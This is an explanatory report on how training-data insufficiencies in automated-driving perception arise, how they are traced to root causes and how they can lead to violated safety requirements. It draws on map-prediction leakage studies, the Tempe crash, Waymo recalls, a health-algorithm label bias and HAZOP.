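*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) shows how large the effect of leakage can be in map prediction, where models use a car's sensors to draw the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around it. Most such models are trained and tested on nuScenes or Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets. Both datasets keep each driving sequence entirely in either the training set or the test set, but their cars drove along the same streets many times. In nuScenes, 85.5% of the test samples were recorded within 5 metres of a training sample, compared with 41.9% in Argoverse 2.

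The researchers divided the same cities into separate districts for training, validation and testing, with a similar mix of neighbourhoods in each. For nuScenes, they also balanced weather and time of day. This reduced the overlap to 1.1% in nuScenes and zero in Argoverse 2. In a harder test, they held out whole cities in Argoverse 2 and whole areas of Singapore in nuScenes. The table gives the mean average precision of MapTRv2, one of the stronger models, with only camera input. A predicted line counts as correct if it lies close enough to the true one.

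| Split | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Separate districts | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Separate cities or areas | 21.4 | 45.5 |

With the original split, another model accurately drew road edges that were completely hidden in the camera images. It had apparently recognised the location and reproduced the map from training. The smaller drop for Argoverse 2 is consistent with its lower overlap and wider coverage, about 17 square kilometres compared with 5 for nuScenes.

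To test whether more data would help, the researchers also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many nuScenes samples from the same drives. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by no more than 0.7 points on the separate districts. A team using the original split would have concluded that the extra data had greatly improved the model.

The ranking of the models stayed largely the same, so leakage had little effect on comparisons between them. Some design conclusions did change. For example, training the model to estimate depth as well had raised its score on the original nuScenes split but brought no significant gain on the new one. For safety, the absolute score matters most, because a requirement such as SR1 sets a fixed limit. The original nuScenes split was designed for detecting moving objects such as cars, which are rarely in the same place twice. Traffic signs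 don't move, so a sign detector can memorise them much as these models memorised roads.

### Searching for near-copies

Without reliable location records, developers can search for images that look alike. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) uses a perceptual hash, which converts each image into a short string of bits. Unlike a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if one pixel changes, a perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes an image or adjusts its colours. The method compares the hash of every training image with that of every test image and treats a small number of differing bits as a sign of a near-copy.

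Checking each of the sign detector's 41,600 development images against each of its 10,400 internal test images takes about 433 million comparisons. Each comparison is quick, but someone has to choose the threshold and review the matches. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) compared two types of hash on a collection of overhead images. Both found considerable duplication between the official training, validation and test sets, and the perceptual hash produced fewer false matches than the one based on average brightness. Some models reproduced errors in the validation labels, which indicates that they had memorised them from copies in the training set.

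A hash can fail to match two photographs of the same junction taken from different angles or in different weather. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, describe a more tolerant search that compares the outputs of a neural network, but it needs more computing and careful tuning. Most of the ten engineers they interviewed at a carmaker knew about leakage, but usually discovered it through a suspicious result rather than with a tool. The machine-learning engineers thought of it as a mistake in splitting data, while those in design and verification thought more about whether the data covered the right scenarios. If nobody is clearly responsible for the split, each group may assume that another has checked it.

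### Rules for separating data

Developers should group related images before splitting the data, then keep each group within one of the resulting datasets. The right grouping depends on what the model could memorise and where people will use it.

| Separate by | Rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording or patient | Keep all frames of a drive, or all images of a patient, together | Far fewer independent test cases than images |
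| Place | Keep each street or district together, and leave a gap at the boundaries | Accurate location records, and less variety in each dataset |
| Time | Test on data recorded after the training data | A delay while the team collects and labels new data |
| Source | Hold out a whole hospital, city or camera car | Less data for training |

Splitting the data by recording is the minimum, but it would not have prevented the overlap in nuScenes. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* treats datasets that all come from the same streets, weather and traffic as another violation of independence. Copies also need to stay in the same set as their originals. If developers make a rainy version of a training image after the split, they should put it in the training set and search for duplicates again before testing.

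Testing a model on data collected after its training data can reveal that performance has declined, but not always why. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, a model's AUC fell from 0.76 on its original test set to 0.67 on a larger, more recent one. The passage of time and the patients' vaccination status, age and severity of illness could all have contributed.

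Holding out a source, such as a city, gives the best evidence about new locations, but one city may be unusually easy or hard. Developers can hold out each city in turn and average the results, but they must then train the model once per city. Cities also rarely contribute equal amounts of data, and Boston alone accounts for 55% of nuScenes. Once developers have used a held-out city to choose between models, it no longer provides an independent test. If they add its images to the training data before release, they no longer have a test result for the model they are releasing.

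Strict separation makes rare conditions harder to test. Three frames of each of 20 signs in heavy rain would supply 60 images but only 20 independent signs, and a team needs 59 to show a miss rate below 5%.

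## Where insufficiencies come from, and how they are traced

Developers can tell by counting that a dataset has too few images of heavy rain, but to find out why, as Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires, they have to examine how the dataset was created.

### What makes something a root cause

A root cause is the earliest decision, omission or process weakness whose correction would have prevented the insufficiency. To test a candidate cause, analysts ask whether the insufficiency would still have occurred if that one thing had been changed and the rest of the process left alone.

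Two things can occur together without one causing the other. Suppose every batch of images from one contractor lacks rain, but that contractor only worked in July. Hiring a different contractor for July would still produce images without rain. In *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, Adee (2023) represents such dependencies as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. To model an intervention, the analyst sets one variable to a chosen value and deletes the arrows leading into it. In the July example, arrows run from the month to both the contractor and the rain, but none runs from the contractor to the rain. Changing the contractor in the model therefore has no effect on the rain, but changing the month does.

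Published lists of causes can mix root causes with insufficiencies. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) lists 24 underlying causes of AI failures, which it calls "AI hazards". Eleven of them can arise while developers collect and prepare data. Some of the eleven, such as incorrect labels and insufficient data representation, are themselves insufficiencies, so their own causes still need to be found. Others, such as a poor understanding of the data, are closer to root causes because they concern what people did or failed to do.

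### From the specification to the finished files

Dataset insufficiencies can originate before any images are collected. In Hawkins's account, engineers specify the operational design domain in stages, adding detail as they learn which features of the environment affect the detector. If they list rain but not the spray that lorries throw up from a wet road, nobody will ask for images of spray.

A data request can also go wrong when the specification is complete. Schmitt and colleagues warn that the seasons may change if a request is late or takes too long to fulfil. A team that asks for low winter sun in January but sends its cars out in May will get images of a high sun. Schmitt and colleagues recommend stating constraints such as season, place, time of day and precipitation in the request.

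A dataset may lack the events that matter most because those events destroy the hardware recording them. In *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), a product owner who works with vehicle fleet data reports that this happens in the most severe crashes. The product owner estimates that a team with 10,000 recorded crashes could still lack the most important 10%, which account for 95% of fatal accidents. Recording more crashes with the same hardware would mostly add milder ones, so the team would need a tougher recorder or another source of data.

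Developers then select which recordings to keep, and cleaning can remove conditions the model will later encounter. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) describes eye-disease models trained on noise-free images that failed in use when the images contained small specks of dust. Balancing the classes carries a similar risk. Hawkins's developers discard surplus images of speed-restriction signs. If they had 6,000 such images, including 60 taken in heavy rain, and kept 1,200 at random, about 12 of the rainy ones would remain.

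Annotation rules can create gaps in a dataset even when annotators follow them perfectly. One example requirement in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* rejects annotated pedestrians who are more than 70% hidden. A child stepping out from behind a parked van is more than 70% hidden at first. If the car has to react at that moment, the rule excludes annotations the dataset needs, and it does so in every image with a pedestrian that hidden.

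Processing can damage data after annotation. The same paper calls for removing personal details to protect privacy, but software that blurs number plates could also blur small signs with writing on them. Nobody will notice the error if the software runs after the last quality check.

### Inherited insufficiencies

Some causes lie in work that another team did for another purpose. Hawkins's developers, for example, reuse weights from a truck network. He argues that the truck and the car encounter similar enough scenes that reusing the weights speeds up training without compromising the safety requirements. However, a truck's camera usually sits higher than a car's and views signs from a different angle. His first data requirement, DR1, is that images reflect the mounting position of the car's camera, but he does not describe checking the truck's images against it.

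Further training on the 41,600 development images will overwrite much of what the network learned from the truck, but probably least where the new images are scarce, as in heavy rain. If the truck drove through many storms, what remains could make the detector better in rain than one would expect from its own dataset. A later team that started from a different network could then lose that ability without knowing where it came from.

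Teams also inherit problems by reusing datasets. One practitioner told Gopinath and colleagues that such data "was not created for how we use it". Map-prediction models memorised the streets in nuScenes, and the root cause was reusing a split designed for another task without checking whether it suited the new one.

Correcting inherited files does not correct a model that has already been trained on them. Another interviewee gave the example of a straight line fitted to personal records, which stays where it was when one person's record is deleted. If the truck's images turn out to have wrong labels, the developers have to retrain from a point before the network was trained on those images, or show that later training has removed the labels' effect.

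### Data cascades

Budgets, incentives and missing expertise often lead to mistakes at individual stages. Sambasivan and colleagues, all at Google, studied these pressures in 2020 by interviewing 53 AI practitioners. Of these, 23 worked in or on projects based in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries. Their projects included cancer detection, landslide detection and suicide prevention. The researchers coined the term "data cascade" for a chain of events in which a data problem compounds and causes harm later.

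Of the 53 practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a single project. The effects appeared late, with few warning signs, and included costly rework, abandoned projects and harm to communities. The researchers judged most cascades avoidable and traced many to conventions that reward model work more than data work. Developers also depended on specialists for knowledge they lacked, such as what a fractured bone looks like on an X-ray.

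The percentages describe these 53 people, whom the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, and rely on the interviewees' own accounts of the causes, so they don't measure the rate of cascades in the industry. Many of the projects were also in places where good data are hard to get, so a well-funded carmaker might expect fewer cascades.

Later interviews suggest that money doesn't remove the problem. For *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (2024), Qian, Reif and Kahng interviewed ten people at Google. According to Gopinath and colleagues' summary, the practitioners prioritised data quality but had no shared definition of it and often judged it by ad hoc inspection. Gopinath and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026, nine of them in automotive and other safety-critical work. Individual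 teams owned a data source, a model or a check, but no one owned the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. In one case, an uneven mix of regions in the training data appeared later as a directional bias in a car's driving.

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed industry professionals and researchers for their master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*. They found that some individuals knew of ISO/PAS 8800, but that their organisations mostly had no formal framework for following it. Both 2026 studies are small, but if no one is responsible for the whole chain, it is hard to see who would carry out the search for root causes that Clause 11 requires.

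### Three possible reasons for the missing rain

Hawkins gives no cause for the shortage of heavy rain, so the three below are hypothetical, as are the figures that follow.

| Hypothetical cause | What the records would show | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| The camera cars drove only in a dry summer | The request asks for heavy rain, but the raw recordings contain little | Schedule drives for wet months, or send cars out when storms are forecast |
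| A filter discards blurred frames, and rain blurs them | The raw recordings contain much more heavy rain than the dataset | Change the filter and recover the discarded frames |
| Nobody required images of heavy rain | Neither the dataset requirements nor the request mentions it | Add the requirement and check future requests against it |

The easiest test is to rerun the selection on the raw recordings with the filter off and count the frames. Suppose the cars recorded 120 frames of heavy rain and the filter discarded 90% of them, leaving 12. If the team blamed the weather and repeated the campaign over a whole year, it might record 600 such frames, but the filter would keep only 60. The team can't run this test if it has deleted the frames it filtered out, so it should at least log how many frames the filter removes under each condition.

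If the raw recordings also lack rain, the team can compare the dates of the drives with weather records and check whether the original request included rain. If it did not, adding one drive in a storm is not enough, because the requirement is still missing. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes collection plans that minimise the distance driven while covering the required conditions. Such a plan will leave out heavy rain every time unless a requirement includes it. The crews may also have chosen the summer because nobody asked for rain. In that case, the missing requirement is the root cause if adding it would have changed the schedule.

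The synthetic images that Hawkins's developers added would raise the count in all three cases, so the higher count is not evidence of which cause was at work.

### From a wrong output back to the data

The search for a cause often starts with a failure, such as a car driving past a stop sign. Engineers then have to find out which training data, if any, contributed to the error before they can ask who chose those data. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a detector that recognises pedestrians with darker skin less reliably. The training data may be biased, but the developers may also have chosen an unsuitable loss function or performance measure.

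The most direct way to measure one image's contribution is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the loss on the misread sign changes. If one training run takes ten hours, doing this for each of the 41,600 development images would take more than 47 years of computing. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), estimate the result without retraining:

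change in test loss if z is removed ≈ (1/n) × g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is one of the n training examples. The gradient g lists how fast the loss on one example rises as each weight increases. The Hessian, H, is a table of how the gradient of the average training loss changes with each weight. H⁻¹ g(z)/n estimates how far the weights would move if z were removed from training, and multiplying by g(test) converts that movement into a change in the loss on the test image. If the result is negative, z contributed to the error, and if it is positive, z was helping.

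For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which it predicts for every input, and its loss is half the squared error. The best weight is then the average of the labels. If 100 labels average 10 and one of them is 60, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient for that label is 10 − 60 = −50. By the formula, removing the label would change the weight by −50/100 = −0.5, to 9.5. The exact average of the remaining labels is about 9.495.

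Koh and Liang tested the method on a gap they had created. Of about 20,000 diabetic patients in a set of hospital records, 24 were children under ten, and 3 of these had returned to hospital after treatment. The researchers deleted the records of 20 children who had not returned, so 3 of the 4 left in the data had returned. A simple model then wrongly predicted a return for many other children. For one of these errors, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The method could identify only the children still in the data, so the researchers had to infer that others were missing. Similarly, it might link a missed stop sign to a few blurred images, but it can't identify the rainy images that nobody collected.

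Large networks violate the assumptions behind the influence-function formula, which requires training to have reached a single lowest point of the loss. A network's loss has flat and downward-curving directions, and developers often stop training early. A network with seven million weights also has a Hessian with 49 trillion entries, so practical methods must approximate it. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often poor for deeper ones. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae and colleagues found that the estimates poorly match the effect of retraining from scratch without an example. The estimates are closer to the effect of adjusting the trained model to drop the example while keeping its weights and other predictions nearly unchanged.

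Newer methods try to predict the effect of retraining. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) compresses the gradients by random projection and averages over several trained models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports that earlier methods' estimates for large models often correlate only weakly with the true effect of removing data. It differentiates through the whole training run, which gives far more accurate predictions but requires a separate calculation for each output the engineers want to explain. Its predictions also apply to one particular run, and a second run with a different random start may produce a model that makes a different error.

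Even exact retraining can miss harmful examples that have near-copies. If the camera recorded a mislabelled sign in 20 frames, removing one frame changes almost nothing because the model still learns the same mistake from the other 19. Each frame then appears harmless, even though the group is harmful. Engineers should therefore remove all frames of a sign, or all images from a storm, together.

Adding data works in the same way but needs a comparison, because any extra images might help. To test whether a shortage of rainy images caused the model to miss the sign, engineers could train one set of models with 400 extra images of signs in heavy rain and another with 400 extra images of signs in dry weather, using several random starts for each. If the miss rate in rain falls from 40% to 15% with the rainy images but only to 39% with the dry ones, the shortage contributed to the error. The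 engineers still need records of requests, filters and schedules to find out what caused the shortage.

The people Gopinath and colleagues interviewed in 2026 relied on such experiments. One described models that plan a path directly from sensor data as "just a bunch of tensors" and diagnosed their errors by changing something and comparing the results. Another ran a trained model over all its data and treated an unusually high loss as a sign of an annotation error. This check takes much less computation than attribution but, like confident learning, misses errors that the model has learned to reproduce.

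### When several causes combine

Many researchers who study accidents reject the search for a root cause. Richard Cook, a physician, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that serious failures need several contributing faults, none of which is enough alone, and that naming one of them as the root cause reflects a wish to assign blame more than an understanding of the failure. Data cascades fit this description. So does the missing rain, if the crews drove only in summer and a filter also removed blurred frames. With the figures used earlier, the number of heavy-rain images in the dataset would be:

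| | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Summer only | 12 | 120 |
| Whole year | 60 | 600 |

If the detector needs 300 such images, neither change alone would have been enough, so testing one change at a time would find no root cause. Engineers can repair this weakness in the definition by testing combinations to find the smallest set of changes that would have prevented the shortage, which here includes both. If the detector needs 100 images, switching off the filter would have been enough. If it needs only 50, either change would have been enough. Under the definition, the root cause is then the schedule because it came first, but the filter may be the better thing to fix, since it probably also discards frames blurred by fog or darkness.

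The intervention test limits how far back a team needs to go to find the "earliest" decision, even though every decision follows from earlier ones. The summer schedule followed from a budget, and the budget from a board meeting. But a larger budget counts as a correction only if it would have produced images of rain, and the crews might have spent it on more summer driving.

Methods that treat causes separately can miss combinations of causes. Adee notes that failure mode and effects analysis assumes single-point failures, while fault trees assume independent basic events. A causal network can represent causes that depend on one another, but its first version contains only the causes that the experts thought of. In Adee's study of a laser-scanner system that detects vehicles, the first analysis included occlusion, reflection, truncation and weather as influences on whether vehicles were missed.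 He added traffic density after a statistical search of the data.

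## How an insufficiency leads to a violated safety requirement

A shortage of heavy-rain images in the training data can lead to an injury only if it weakens the stop-sign detector, the car approaches a stop sign in heavy rain, the detector misses the sign in too many frames, and the car drives on while someone is crossing.

### The causal chain

| Step | In the sign-detector example | What can prevent the next step |
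|---|---|---|
| Dataset insufficiency | The training data contain too few images of heavy rain | The network generalises from lighter rain |
| Weakness in the model | The network responds poorly to rain-streaked signs | The car detects heavy rain and stays out of it |
| Triggering condition | Heavy rain falls as the car approaches a stop sign | The sign is large, clean and well lit |
| Wrong output | The detector misses the sign in some frames | The misses stay within the 5% that SR1 allows |
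| Violated requirement | The detector misses more than 5% of frames | A map or another sensor supplies the sign |
| Hazard | The car drives past the sign without stopping | Nobody is crossing, or another driver brakes |
| Harm | The car hits someone | |

In ISO 21448, an output insufficiency is a wrong output, such as a missed object or a wrong prediction. The error can arise after detection. Fu and colleagues describe a test car that correctly detected and tracked a pedestrian but failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross, so the human driver had to take over.

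An output can also be accurate but dangerous. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) gives the example of a lane-keeping function whose training data contained no temporary or removed lane markings. The function may locate an old painted line precisely and steer the car into the neighbouring lane, and a test of how accurately it locates lines would find no error. Conversely, a slightly wrong distance estimate can be harmless. The paper also separates the limit in a requirement from the limit of safety, because an output can satisfy a badly chosen requirement and still be unsafe. If 95% was the wrong figure for SR1, testing the detector against SR1 won't reveal the mistake.

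### Why many gaps never cause harm

Most gaps do no harm because every later step also has to occur. Take a million approaches to stop signs, with invented figures:

| Condition | Share | Approaches left |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain is falling | 2% | 20,000 |
| The detector doesn't report the sign in time | 5% | 1,000 |
| The map and other sensors also fail to supply it | 10% | 100 |
| Someone is in the car's path | 2% | 2 |
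| Nobody manages to avoid the collision | 50% | 1 |

If cars have one collision for every million stop signs they pass, test cars that together pass 1,000 a day would take nearly three years to reach a million, so the developers might never see a collision. A fleet that passes a million a day would have about one collision a day.

Each share in the table must be conditional on the rows above it. Rain that blurs the camera image also scatters a laser scanner's light, lengthens braking distances and makes it harder for other drivers to see. If the map and other sensors fail half the time in heavy rain, and people avoid the collision only one time in five, the table ends with eight collisions instead of one. Engineers who measured the backup sensors' failure rate in dry weather would underestimate the risk.

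### An average that passes

The law of total probability gives the overall detection rate as the rate under each condition, weighted by how often the condition occurs:

P(detected) = P(detected | rain) × P(rain) + P(detected | no rain) × P(no rain)

The vertical bar means "given", and "rain" here means heavy rain. Suppose that heavy rain accounts for 2% of the frames with a stop sign within 80 metres, and that the detector finds the sign in 60% of those frames and 97% of the rest:

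0.60 × 0.02 + 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.012 + 0.9506 = 0.9626

The detector's average detection rate of 96.26% satisfies SR1, although it misses two in five frames in heavy rain. It would pass even if it missed every frame in heavy rain, because the other frames alone contribute 95.06 percentage points. Heavy rain makes up 2% of the frames but accounts for about 21% of the misses.

MLR2 is intended to expose this problem by requiring performance to hold across the six environmental features. A detector that finds only 60% of signs in heavy rain would probably fall short of the required average precision in those conditions.

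The result also depends on where the car drives. If heavy rain accounted for 6% of frames, the same detector would find 94.78% of the signs and fail SR1. The detector fails once heavy rain exceeds about 5.4% of frames, so moving the car to a wetter region could violate the requirement even if the model stayed the same. Too little rain in the test data raises the measured rate, which would be 97.0% if only 0.01% of the test frames had heavy rain.

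### Exposure, severity and controllability

How much a violation matters depends on the situation in which it occurs. ISO 26262 classifies severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain), exposure from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) (Abbaspour et al.). When all three classes are 1 or above, the sum of their numbers gives the same automotive safety integrity level as the standard's table. A sum of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

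Missing a stop sign can kill someone, and cars approach stop signs on most journeys, so S3 and E4 are plausible ratings. If a driver can normally brake in time (C2), the ratings add up to 9 and the level is C. Without a driver, controllability becomes C3 and the level rises to D, even though the detector and its data are the same.

The automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) depends on how analysts describe the situation. If they assess "approaching a stop sign in heavy rain" and rate the exposure E2, the driverless car's ASIL falls from D to B. Narrowing the situation to heavy rain with a damaged sign could lower it to A, although the crossings are no safer. ASILs apply to faults, so a low one doesn't remove the need to assess functional insufficiencies under ISO 21448.

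### Missed frames in a row

Two detectors with the same miss rate can pose very different risks. Suppose the camera records each sign in 20 frames, the decision component brakes only after three detections, and the detector misses the sign in 40% of frames in heavy rain.

If misses are independent, the chance of detecting a sign fewer than three times is about one in 200,000. If the detector instead misses every frame of 40% of the signs and no frames of the rest, the car drives past two signs in five. Real misses usually fall between these extremes, so engineers need to record the length of each run of misses as well as the total number.

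The timing of the misses also matters. Several misses in a row while the sign is 80 metres away may only delay braking, but if they continue until the car can no longer stop in time, later detections cannot correct the error.

Scattered errors are safe only if the rest of the system can compensate for them. The first time on record that an automated test car struck and killed a pedestrian, its system detected her several seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her.

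### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

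| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
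| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that the pedestrian was moving across the road. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had intended, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car covered nearly 19 metres in that second and hit her at 39 mph.

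The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to address their complacency. The technical findings suggest faults in the specification, which made no provision for people crossing mid-block, and in the design, which discarded positions and suppressed braking. Too few training examples of people pushing bicycles could have caused the changing classifications, but the NTSB attributed them to the difficulty of identifying objects and did not blame training data.

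Uber had the chance to learn of the problem. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block. More recordings of such crossings would not have corrected the path predictor, because mid-block crossing was not among the behaviours it could predict.

Uber had also switched off the car's built-in automatic emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar and the one in Uber's system could interfere with each other. This braking could have prevented the collision. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

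### Recalls of driverless cars, 2025–2026

Later cases come mainly from manufacturers' recall reports, published by the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Three recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, show how far these reports trace a cause.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and it then sometimes calculated that the stopped car was in the bus's way. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles and linked 12 traffic citations, but no collisions, to the behaviour.

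This account suggests that the cause was the design, because the software prioritized moving out of the way over staying still. Waymo might have changed the prediction method by retraining a model on new data, rewriting code or both, but the report doesn't specify which, and its field for describing the cause is empty. Waymo finished updating the cars in November 2025, yet Geo.tv's *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that the NTSB is investigating another illegal pass of a stopped school bus in January 2026.

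On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, Texas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as follows: on faster roads, the car may slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. Because the car detects the water, this points more to a flaw in the specified or designed response than to a lack of flood images in the training data. But a model that misjudged the depth could produce the same behaviour, so the description doesn't rule out a data problem.

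Waymo cars entered closed motorway lanes or construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first explanation points to design. The second describes a wrong output, which could have come from too few training images of such zones, an outdated map, sensor limits or something else. Waymo kept the "and/or" in another version it submitted to NHTSA on 2 July.

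All 13 incidents fell on three days. The Washington Times (2026) lists one on 11 April and five on 19 April in the Phoenix area, then seven on 18 May near San Francisco. Cars that run the same software can fail in the same way at the same roadworks, so the incidents are not 13 independent failures. A safety estimate that treats failures as independent would underestimate the chance of several on one day.

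Waymo updated the software and resumed motorway driving on 25 June. In November it issued another recall, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. The company reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without collisions or injuries (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's motor-vehicle department called the driverless motorway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars off motorways, which avoids the triggering condition but leaves the weakness in place. The recurrence shows that the June update didn't remove every cause, but it doesn't show whether the remaining cause lies in data.

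### Why public reports rarely establish a data cause

None of these defect descriptions mentions training data. This omission is only weak evidence that the data were adequate, because a manufacturer can describe a dangerous behaviour and its remedy without disclosing anything about the dataset.

Outsiders also tend to learn of a problem from what the car does on the road. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation, lists media reports as the prompt. Fu and colleagues found California's disengagement reports often ambiguous because companies describe causes in different amounts of detail, so they also watched more than ten hours of road-test videos and compared the street with the display inside the car. In one video, a traffic-light pole on the street was missing from the display. Such a comparison can identify a wrong output, but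 the cause could be the sensor, the model, its training data or the display.

To trace the error further, investigators would need the recorded sensor input, the exact version of the model and its training data, and they would have to retrain the model with only the data changed. A successful repair is weak evidence of the cause, because companies usually change several things at once. In simulation, Uber's software of September 2018 avoided the Tempe collision by braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But Uber had by then changed how the system predicted paths, kept track of reclassified objects and braked in emergencies, so the simulation can't separate the effects of these changes from those of any improvement in the classifier. Waymo's school-bus update likewise included other changes to how its cars behaved around the buses.

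### A medical tool trained on the wrong label

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues traced a failure in a commercial algorithm to its labels. American health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for extra care. The researchers could trace the failure because they had the algorithm's scores, the data behind them and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

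The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs but had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of each patient's care. Care for the hospital's Black patients cost about $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing it against its cost labels would have revealed little wrong. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

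The cost labels recorded spending accurately, but spending was a poor measure of need. The root cause of this insufficiency was the decision to use spending as the label. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that selecting equally sick Black and White patients would raise the Black share of those automatically chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to change the label. In data from about 3.7 million patients, an index combining predicted health with predicted cost reduced the measured bias by 84%. The crash and recall reports lack this kind of comparison, in which the label changes and the rest of the method stays largely the same. The study established who was less likely to receive extra care, but it didn't count how many patients became sicker or died as a result.

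## Methods for analysing the safety of a dataset

Obermeyer and colleagues found the wrong label only after health systems had used the algorithm on patients. Safety engineers try to find such problems earlier, using methods first developed for chemical plants, aircraft and factories. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for safety analyses of a dataset's requirements, its design (the plan for collecting, labelling and dividing the data) and its implementation (carrying out that plan). The paper recommends using four methods together and matches each to the stages it suits best.

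| Method | Starting point | Question about heavy rain | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | A guide word, such as "less" | What if the dataset has less heavy rain than intended? | Requirements, design |
| FMEA | One way a part or step can fail | What happens if the data request omits heavy rain? | Design, implementation |
| Fault tree analysis | A hazard | What could make the car drive past a stop sign in heavy rain? | Design, implementation |
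| STPA | An instruction or decision | When would it be unsafe to end the collection? | Requirements, design |

### HAZOP

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the early 1970s. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains that HAZOP assumes danger arises when a system deviates from what its designers intended. A team of specialists divides the system into parts, lists the attributes of each part and combines every attribute with a set of guide words. In an example from *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), a valve's attribute "flow" and the guide words "too much" produce the deviation "too much flow". The team then discusses what could cause each deviation, what harm could follow and how to prevent it.

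Applied to the images of heavy rain, the guide words might produce these deviations:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | No image shows heavy rain | The camera cars drove only in summer |
| Less | There are too few images of heavy rain | A filter discards blurred frames |
| More | One storm supplies most of the images | The crews stopped after reaching the target number |
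| Part of | All the heavy rain falls in daylight | The crews worked only day shifts |
| Wrong | Annotators record heavy rain as medium | The labelling guideline sets no limits for each level |
| Other than | The images show simulated rain | Simulation was cheaper than driving |

Counting the heavy-rain images would reveal only the first two deviations, so a HAZOP can find problems that a coverage figure misses. The team still has to check the data, because a HAZOP identifies only possible problems.

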